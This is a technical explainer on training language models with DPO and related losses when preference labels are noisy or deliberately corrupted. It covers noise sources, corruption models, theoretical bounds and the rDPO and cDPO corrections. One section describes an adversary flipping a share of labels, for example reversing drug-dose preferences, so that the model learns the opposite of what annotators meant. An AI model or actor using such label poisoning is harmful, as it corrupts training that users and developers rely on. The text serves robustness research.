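# Provably robust preference optimisation: training language models on noisy or adversarial preference labels

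## How preference training works and how its labels go wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. Usually a developer samples both answers from an existing model and asks a person, or a second model acting as judge, to choose between them. Someone who could not write a good summary, or score summaries consistently out of ten, can often still tell which of two is better. But some labels are wrong, by accident or by design, and a line of theoretical work has tried to prove how well a model can learn despite them.

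As of 2026, preference training is one part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from raw text. For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each answer. Preference pairs are still useful for qualities that have no such check, such as tone or the quality of a summary, and researchers still train on them in large numbers. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) worked with 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, a public service for comparing chatbots. The leading laboratories publish little about how much each part of post-training contributes.

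### From labels to a trained model

Learning from labels requires an assumption about how labels arise. Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden true reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

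When two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. Even honest labels therefore sometimes favour the worse answer, which makes bad labels harder to count.

There are two routes from labels to a trained model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a separate reward model r, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the answer labelled as preferred and y_l the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, or policy π, to maximise

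$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed starting model, the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. For a single prompt, define a policy that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

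$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

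Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Bradley-Terry, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both, so it drops out. Put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the optimal policy, and the difference in reward, with its terms regrouped by model, becomes the margin:

$$m = \beta\left[\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\,\right].$$

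The DPO loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), the negative log-probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the label. If training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero. A margin becomes positive if the model moves towards the answer labelled as preferred, relative to the other one, and negative if it moves the opposite way, against the label.

Differentiating −log σ(m) with respect to m gives −σ(−m), so the gradient for one pair is

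$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. It equals 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at −3, so a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts has about twenty times the weight of one it already fits well. This weighting is sensible on clean data, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. On noisy data it is a problem because, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO*, a large weight may mean only that the label is wrong. A mislabelled pair keeps nearly its full weight for as long as the model strongly favours the other answer, while correctly labelled pairs lose weight as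 the model learns them. The weight never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any one pair, but the loss cannot distinguish a correct label that is hard to learn from a wrong one.

### Where bad labels come from

Some bad labels are plain mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotation in language research, lists sloppiness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling interface. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, add fatigue, and crowd workers who answer at random because they are not paying attention or lack the expertise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a subtler mistake, where a labeller may reward an answer for its confidence even though it is wrong. Such errors do more harm than random ones because they are biased in the same direction and do not average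 out.

AI judges have such biases too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. Both models are long obsolete, so the rates mean little now, but the type of error still matters because it depends on how the pair is presented and not on chance.

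Deliberate manipulation is harder to measure. Driss and colleagues used 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as the work of bots or adversaries. These examples show that manipulation reaches real preference data, but not how often.

Many contested labels involve no mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where every preference was slight. The researchers read samples by hand and traced most of the disagreements to taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. One prompt, for example, told the model to pretend to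 be a PostgreSQL server. One answer introduced itself as a database and the other printed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so this figure overstates the inconsistency, but that probably doesn't account for all of the differences in scores.

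### The 20 to 40% figure

Papers on robust training often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The seven works that Liang and colleagues cite for this range are *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) and the six studies that paper had already collected in a table. Only one row of the table concerns human labellers. That row, taken from the study by Zheng and colleagues, gives 19 to 37% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

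Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts, though Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers. Pairs of these labellers agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The human end of the well-known range therefore measures how often two well-informed people differ, not how often a label is wrong. The other rows of the table cover AI judges and reward models. For example, the 15 to 34% for an AI judge on MT-Bench is how often GPT-4 disagreed with the same labellers, based on agreement rates of 85% and 66%.

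The disagreement rate also overstates how often each labeller is wrong. If there is one right answer and two labellers each miss it independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 73% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them catch mistakes, or it may just have pushed them to conform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labellers who had passed a screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on an instruction-following task.

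*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a comparison in which trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. If annotators have to pick a winner, their labels for many such ties will be close to random.

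Software estimates vary even more. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets and obtained noise rates from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. The SHP figure cannot be a rate of random flips. If 48% of clear-cut labels had been reversed by chance, no reward model could match more than about 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues list one that disagrees with only 26% of SHP's labels. Preference datasets probably mislabel closer to 10% than 40% of clear pairs and also contain many pairs with no settled answer.

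### Four models of corruption

A theorem must specify exactly how the data are corrupted, and the literature uses four definitions of corruption. We can compare them on an example dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, 60 of them about drug doses, with 5% of all pairs corrupted under each definition.

Under **random flips**, each label flips independently with probability ε, the flip rate, which must be below one half. At ε = 0.05 about 50 labels are wrong, spread evenly across the data, and only about three of them concern drug doses. If 90% of people favour an answer, the noisy labels still favour it 86% of the time. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model and assumes that the learner knows ε. It adds the flips to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model, whereas Gao and colleagues count as noise every label that goes against the answer with the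 higher true reward. A noise rate from one definition is therefore not valid in a formula based on the other.

With **arbitrary shifts in a few pairs**, most labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but for an unknown few, the probability that y₁ is preferred is σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) + ξ), where the shift ξ can be any size and differs from pair to pair. In the example, 950 pairs have a shift of zero and 50 do not. If y₁ is the better answer about a dose and its reward is 2 higher than y₂'s, it should have an 88% chance of being preferred, but a shift of −6 cuts that to 2%.

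An **adversary** is more dangerous. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) considers an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and then choose the values of up to a share α of the labels, but can't change the prompts or answers. With α = 0.05, the attacker controls 50 labels and can use them to reverse 50 of the 60 labels on drug doses. The other 95% of the dataset's labels are untouched, but on this topic the model learns the opposite of what the annotators meant. A learner's guarantees against such an attacker are correspondingly weaker.

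The last model assumes that the **true distribution is near the observed one** and doesn't identify any particular label as wrong. The 1,000 pairs may be a fair sample of a population that differs slightly from the real one. For example, 11% of real questions may concern drug doses rather than 6%, a shift of 5% of the total probability, or real users may prefer shorter answers than the annotators did. A worst-case method defines an ambiguity set, here all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one, and trains for the least favourable distribution in that set.

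Most real causes match these models only loosely. Inattention looks much like random flipping. Privacy protection can match random flipping exactly. In the scheme that Zhou and colleagues study, a mechanism deliberately reverses labels at a rate set by the privacy parameter, epsilon_priv, so the learner knows the flip rate. A judge's taste for long answers does not fit random flipping, because the chance of error depends on the pair. Pan and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise. The adversary model can accommodate it, but only by treating a predictable bias as an intelligent attack. Honest differences of taste fit a shift in population best, since there is no correct label for a method to restore.

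### What "provable" can mean

Papers attach the word "provable" to four properties, and only one of them concerns how good the trained model is.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a corrected version of the DPO loss is unbiased, meaning that for any setting of the model's parameters, its average over random label flips equals the DPO loss for the true label. On a single dataset, the corrected loss can still be far from the clean value, and its spread grows without limit as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

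A loss has an unchanged minimiser if label noise leaves its lowest point in the same place, even if the noise changes the loss's values. Every unbiased loss has this property given unlimited data, but a biased loss can have it too. Liang and colleagues prove that a term they add to the DPO loss has this property for any flip rate below one half. Their full training loss also keeps a portion of the DPO loss, and they prove that flips move the minimiser of that portion.

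ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues show that the quantity it minimises never rises and cannot fall below zero, so that quantity must converge. This argument would hold even if all the discarded pairs were correctly labelled, and therefore does not show that ROPO discards the mislabelled ones.

A bound on the suboptimality gap is the statement most readers probably have in mind. The gap is the expected true reward of the best policy, or of some chosen comparison policy, minus that of the learned one. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, with the KL penalty included in the score. With high probability the gap is at most of order

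$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where N is the number of pairs, R_max the largest possible reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies, δ the allowed probability of failure and C^max a measure of coverage. If rewards run up to 5, the exponential alone multiplies the bound by about 22,000. Bounds of this kind show how error scales with data and noise; they do not predict anyone's win rate.

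### What the bounds assume

Coverage is how well the answers in the data represent those that a good policy would give. Viano and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, which is the ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the model that produced the data, averaged over the policy's own answers. Suppose a good policy gives a certain answer half of the time and the data-producing model gives it once in a thousand. The ratio is 500, and this answer alone adds 250 to the coefficient. Correcting labels does not help, because few comparisons in the data include that answer. C^max is the largest coefficient over all candidate policies, good or bad, because the proof has to rule out training settling on a bad policy whose answers do not appear in the data.

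Chowdhury et al. and Zhou et al. express coverage in terms of features, the numbers a model computes to describe each answer. The data must vary in every direction of the feature space, or the labels carry no information about some parameters.

Such bounds also hold only if the truth lies within the model class. For RLHF, Zhou and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of known, fixed features, and for DPO they assume that the optimal policy has a matching log-linear form. For a language model, this amounts to training only the last layer, whereas practical training usually changes far more. Viano and colleagues make a broader assumption, that the class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward, but no one can check this for a real network. If the truth lies outside the class, more data leads the model to the best fit the class allows, and the gap stops shrinking.

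All of this assumes a single true reward that everyone's labels reflect. The Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split in people's preferences by giving both answers the same reward, but trained reward models do not reliably learn to do this. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. When annotators are split, the "true reward" in a bound is at best an average over people who want different things.

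## How much label noise ordinary DPO tolerates

Ordinary DPO treats every label as correct. With random flips and unlimited data, it is easy to calculate what the model then learns. Suppose answer y₁ has probability P of winning a comparison with y₂, and each label flips with probability ε. An observed label favours y₁ if the true label did and stayed as it was, or if the true label favoured y₂ and flipped. The observed frequency is therefore

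$$P(1-\varepsilon) + (1-P)\,\varepsilon \;=\; P + (1-2P)\,\varepsilon.$$

The average DPO loss is lowest when the model's probability, σ(m), matches the frequency of the labels. Liang and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model therefore learns the label frequency as shifted by noise, instead of P.

If P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the model learns a probability of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.74. In log-odds, the scale of the margin, the preference falls by about half, from 2.2 to 1.05. For this pair, that has about the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. The model still favours y₁, as it would at any flip rate below one half, because the learned probability differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

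Label noise shrinks strong preferences the most. At the same flip rate, a 60% preference becomes 56% and keeps about three fifths of its log-odds, while a 99% preference becomes 79% and keeps less than a third. No learned preference can exceed 80%, so even if annotators almost unanimously judge one answer dangerous, the model learns only about a four-to-one preference against it.

This uneven shrinkage can also reverse the order of answers that annotators never compared directly. Suppose answer B beats C 90% of the time and C beats D 90% of the time, so that B's true reward is 4.4 above D's. Answer A's true reward is 5 above D's, and annotators compare A only with D. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the model learns a margin of 1.05 for B over C and another 1.05 for C over D, or 2.1 in total, but only 1.36 for A over D. It therefore ranks B above A, although A's true reward is higher, and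 more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

### Why finite data can make things worse

The 0.74 is an average over many labels for the same pair, but most datasets have only one label per pair. For a single label, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not stop the margin at 1.05. A network flexible enough to treat each pair separately can fit every label, including the wrong ones.

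Early in training this is not much of a problem. The model mostly learns features that many pairs share, such as whether an answer addresses the question, and on those features the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. Later, the flipped pairs gain a larger share of the gradient weight. If 200 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, they supply 20% of the total weight at the start, when all pairs weigh the same. Once the model has reached a margin of 3 on the correct pairs and −3 on the flipped ones, the flipped pairs supply 83%. Further training then either weakens the shared features, which is the shrinkage in the formula above, or fits the flipped pairs through their individual details. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in its analysis of when it helps to reduce the weight of suspect data. For uniform flips, its condition for an improvement fails near the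 start of training and holds only later, when flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient and DPO tends to memorise them.

Flips also add sampling error, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, separated from the shrinkage in simulations. They used a linear model with known true parameters and averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%. The angle between DPO's estimate and the true parameters was 0.383, compared with 0.150 for a fit to correct labels. rDPO, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, had exactly the same angle error as DPO, although its total error was about a third smaller. The correction therefore restored some of the lost strength but didn't improve the direction, which random flips had made less precise without biasing it. When the flips instead depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, they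 did bias the direction, and DPO's angle error rose to 0.591.

### A guarantee for the early part of training

If memorisation comes late, a model whose training stops early should tolerate a lot of random noise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this for a family of losses that are functions of the margin m. The family includes DPO, with −log σ(m), and two alternatives, IPO, with (m − ½)², and SLiC, with max(0, 1 − m). They measure error as the share of new pairs on which the trained model fails to favour the better answer.

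The proof assumes a much simplified setting. There are only two possible answers, each a single token, as when a model must agree or disagree with a statement. One answer is right for half of the prompts and the other for the rest. The network turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and the embeddings of each half cluster around their own mean direction on a sphere. A parameter γ measures how tightly they cluster. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

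If the two mean directions are far enough apart, then with high probability over a dataset of N pairs,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \qquad \text{whenever} \qquad \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the error, only in the condition. Up to the threshold, then, the guarantee is as good with noise as without it.

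Ordinary DPO can tolerate flipped labels because it weights all pairs equally at the start, so its first update averages their signals. Flips multiply the average signal by 1 − 2ε, while the chance error in it shrinks as 1/√N. The model learns the right direction as long as the average signal is larger than the error. Ignoring logarithms, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Tolerating 40% flips therefore takes nine times as much data as tolerating 20%, and halving γ quadruples the requirement. Close to ε = ½, averaging no longer offsets the flips, and the expected error rises roughly linearly towards one half.

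The strength of the bound depends heavily on γ. With d = 512, as in the simulations, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 at γ = ½. At γ = ⅛, the loosest clustering that Im and Li tried, it is 0.47, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The simulated accuracy followed the same pattern, staying level for longer when the clusters were tighter or the dataset larger.

Im and Li then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's persona evaluations, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. The mean embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 apart for the behaviour "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model stayed accurate up to a higher flip rate on the first behaviour. The instruction-tuned version separated the groups further and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, separated them less and tolerated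 less noise. Tolerance therefore depends on the model's representation as well as on the dataset, and a developer can measure the separation before training.

The result covers only whether the model orders two given answers correctly, and a model can do that while its preferences are too weak to change much of what it writes. It also assumes that flips are independent of the prompt. Im and Li expect it to extend to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of ε. The simulations by Luo and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since flips tied to a feature did much more damage than random ones over the same range of rates.

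### Measured losses

No comparable theorem exists for full-length answers, and the evidence comes from experiments that inject noise into the labels. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2024, using DPO to train T5-Large, a long-obsolete model with 770 million parameters, on summaries and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and also judged how often the trained model beat the model from before DPO training. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fell below half when the labels were purely random.

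Later papers often quote the 30-point drop without its context. Liang and colleagues, for example, write that a 10% increase in noise may reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. That applies only at the high-noise end of the curve, where labels are already close to random.

Two studies from late 2026 give figures for newer models. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs (passes through the data) on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. They used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Zhu and colleagues trained on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH dataset, apparently with Llama-2-7B, their main model. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model with the starting model, and a classifier to count safe answers.

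| DPO result at flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues: win rate against the starting model | – | – | 59.3% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues: safe answers | – | – | 45% | 42% | 38% |

The Qwen result is more reliable because it averages three training runs and includes a noise-free baseline. In a related experiment, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, whose benchmark Luo and colleagues reused, found that the same starting model with no preference training won 21.6% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. The comparison is rough because their DPO model had trained for only one epoch, but it suggests that flipping 30% of the labels erased about half of the gain from preference training.

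The safety figures come from only 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 5 points, and the fall from 45% to 38% could be partly chance. There is also no noise-free row to show how much the first 20% of flips lowered safety.

In a larger experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, generated up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained small reward models on them. The gain in true reward grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. This curve explained about 95% of the variation with noisy labels, compared with 99% with noiseless labels.

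The curve kept its shape under noise here, which could happen even if noise lowered every point on it. In the accompanying theory, the guaranteed gain grows at the same rate with or without noise, but its constant depends on the noise level, and the researchers suggest that more data are needed before the errors average out. They used the reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or to reweight those answers, and did not train a policy with DPO.

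### Why some losses are steep and others mild

Studies disagree partly because they test different noise rates. The surviving signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so going from 10% to 20% flips removes a quarter of it, while going from 40% to 45% removes half.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Between 20% and 30% flips, DPO lost 7 points in the Qwen experiment and 2.5 in the harmlessness experiment. The Qwen experiment compared it with a model trained on better labels, while the harmlessness experiment used a model with no preference training, which is much easier to beat. The same noisy model could lose clearly to the first and still beat the second. Im and Li measured accuracy at ordering two given answers, which is an even easier test because it ignores the strength of preference. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty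 did not help. Shrinkage may also explain this result, because random flips already keep the policy close to the reference model.

How much noise DPO tolerates also depends on how noise is defined. Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the 33.6% are on pairs of answers of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. Uniform flips at the same rate would also reverse about a third of the clearest comparisons. The formula at the start of this section counts only flips added to the Bradley-Terry labels, so for Aouad and colleagues' data the flip rate is zero and the target is the correct P.

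The DPO experiments do not show that noise on close pairs is milder at high rates. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between uniform and reward-dependent noise at the same rate, and in the harmlessness experiment the two gave nearly identical results at 40%. This is probably because reward-dependent noise can only reach 40% wrong labels if even fairly clear comparisons are labelled almost at random.

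Finally, studies differ in how many labels are wrong before any noise is added. Gao and colleagues relabelled all their pairs with the reward model they later used for evaluation, so by that standard their noise-free data contained no errors. Experiments that flip labels in an existing dataset start with whatever errors it already has. If 10% of the labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 20% at random leaves 26% wrong, since some flips correct existing errors. Measuring against a "clean" baseline that already contains errors understates the harm from noise.

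## rDPO: correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random label flips make the preferences learned by ordinary DPO closer to an even split. Conservative DPO and rDPO both add a known flip rate ε to the loss. Their formulas look alike, but conservative DPO weakens the learned preferences further, while rDPO restores them.

Both start from the DPO loss, ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so the reversed pair has loss ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m.

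### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, or cDPO, in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. Instead of treating a label as certain, cDPO gives it a weight of 1 − ε and gives the opposite label a weight of ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

This is label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers. For a single pair, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, a margin of about 1.39 if ε = 0.2. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas cDPO does limit how far training raises the margin to fit any one label.

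The difficulty is that the labels have already flipped at rate ε, and smoothing acts like a second round of flips. Let m be the margin in favour of the true label. Averaged over the flips, the cDPO loss is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m) + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(-m),$$

which is the average loss that ordinary DPO would have at a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε). At ε = 0.2 that is a flip rate of 32%. If 90% of people favour an answer, DPO learns a preference of 74% from these labels and cDPO learns 64%.

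### Deriving the unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over the flips is exactly the clean loss ℓ(m). Suppose it has the form aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m), computed from the observed label. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and contributes aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m). With probability ε it is reversed and contributes aℓ(−m) + bℓ(m). The average is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell(-m).$$

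This equals ℓ(m) if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), and so the rDPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The derivation is also the proof of unbiasedness, and it works for any model parameters and any ε below one half.

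We can check this with m = 1 and ε = 0.2. The clean loss is ℓ(1) = 0.313, and ℓ(−1) = 1.313. An unflipped pair has an rDPO loss of (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6, or about −0.02. A flipped pair has a loss of (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6, or about 1.65. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.313, which equals the clean loss. The corresponding average is 0.513 for DPO and 0.633 for cDPO.

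The rDPO loss of a pair has a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which in the example is 0.67, about twice the clean loss itself. At a 40% flip rate it would be 2.4. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But this shrinks the signal by the same factor as the standard deviation, so the labels are no more informative than before.

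The proof does not rely on anything specific to the logistic loss, so the same weights also correct the hinge loss of SLiC, the squared loss of IPO and the training of a separate reward model. A similar correction exists for rewards from an unreliable automatic checker.

The plus sign in cDPO and the minus sign in rDPO are easy to mix up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. The *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's popular training library lists rDPO as the "robust" loss, with the flip rate set through "label_smoothing". An older version also used "label_smoothing" for cDPO when the user kept the default loss. Entering 0.1 could therefore weaken or strengthen the learned preferences, depending on which loss the user chose.

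### How hard each pair pushes

Because both losses equal DPO's plus a multiple of the margin, their gradient weights differ from DPO's by a constant:

$$\text{cDPO: } \sigma(-m)-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{rDPO: } \sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The exact likelihood of a noisy label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Its negative logarithm is another useful loss for comparison, and cDPO's loss is an upper bound on it. Chowdhury and colleagues reject the exact negative log-likelihood as biased because its average over flips is not ℓ(m). With unlimited data, though, it is lowest when σ(m) equals the true preference P. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives its gradient weight, which is σ(−m) multiplied by (1 − 2ε)σ(m)/[(1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε].

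| Gradient weight at ε = 0.2 | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. It helps only because correct labels are in the majority. In the earlier case of 200 flipped labels among 1,000, with margins of 3 on the correct pairs and −3 on the flipped ones, the flipped pairs supply 46% of the gradient weight under rDPO, compared with 83% under DPO, so the correct pairs still win. The net push is 800 × 0.381 − 200 × 1.286, or about 47, which is what 1,000 correctly labelled pairs would produce under DPO.

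Chowdhury and colleagues also argue that the larger weights move the model in the right direction faster. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, rDPO differs from DPO only in multiplying each update by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is the same as raising the learning rate. Adam-family optimisers, the default in Hugging Face's library, largely cancel this uniform scaling. The two methods differ more substantially later, once the margins have spread out.

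### A loss with no floor

The rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. Fitting a label more strongly therefore always lowers the loss, however well the model already fits it. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a single pair is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100, and it keeps falling without limit as the margin grows.

This does no harm when the loss is averaged over flips. A large margin lowers the loss on a correct label and raises it by more on a reversed one, and the two average to ℓ(m), which is never negative. They offset each other only if correct and reversed labels affect the same parameters. A network with enough capacity to give every pair its own margin can fit the reversed labels too, so they no longer limit the margins on the correct ones. In the example, a model that fits all 1,000 labels, including the reversed ones,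 with a margin of 10 has an average rDPO loss of about −3.3. The model with the correct margin of 3 on every true preference has a loss of 0.05, so the rDPO training loss is lower for the model that has memorised the errors. The DPO loss is also lower for that model, but it cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the labels are fitted.

The theory of rDPO avoids the problem by assuming that the parameters, and therefore the margins, are bounded. The loss then has a lower bound, and with enough data per parameter the model cannot fit each label separately. In practice, large networks are trained without such a bound. Early stopping, a small learning rate and features shared between pairs can have a similar effect, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of each is enough.

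The rDPO loss has no lower bound because it applies the correction to the logistic loss. Applying the same correction to IPO gives m² − m/(1 − 2ε) + ¼, which has its minimum at a finite margin. That margin rises from 0.5 with clean labels to 0.83 when 20% of labels are flipped.

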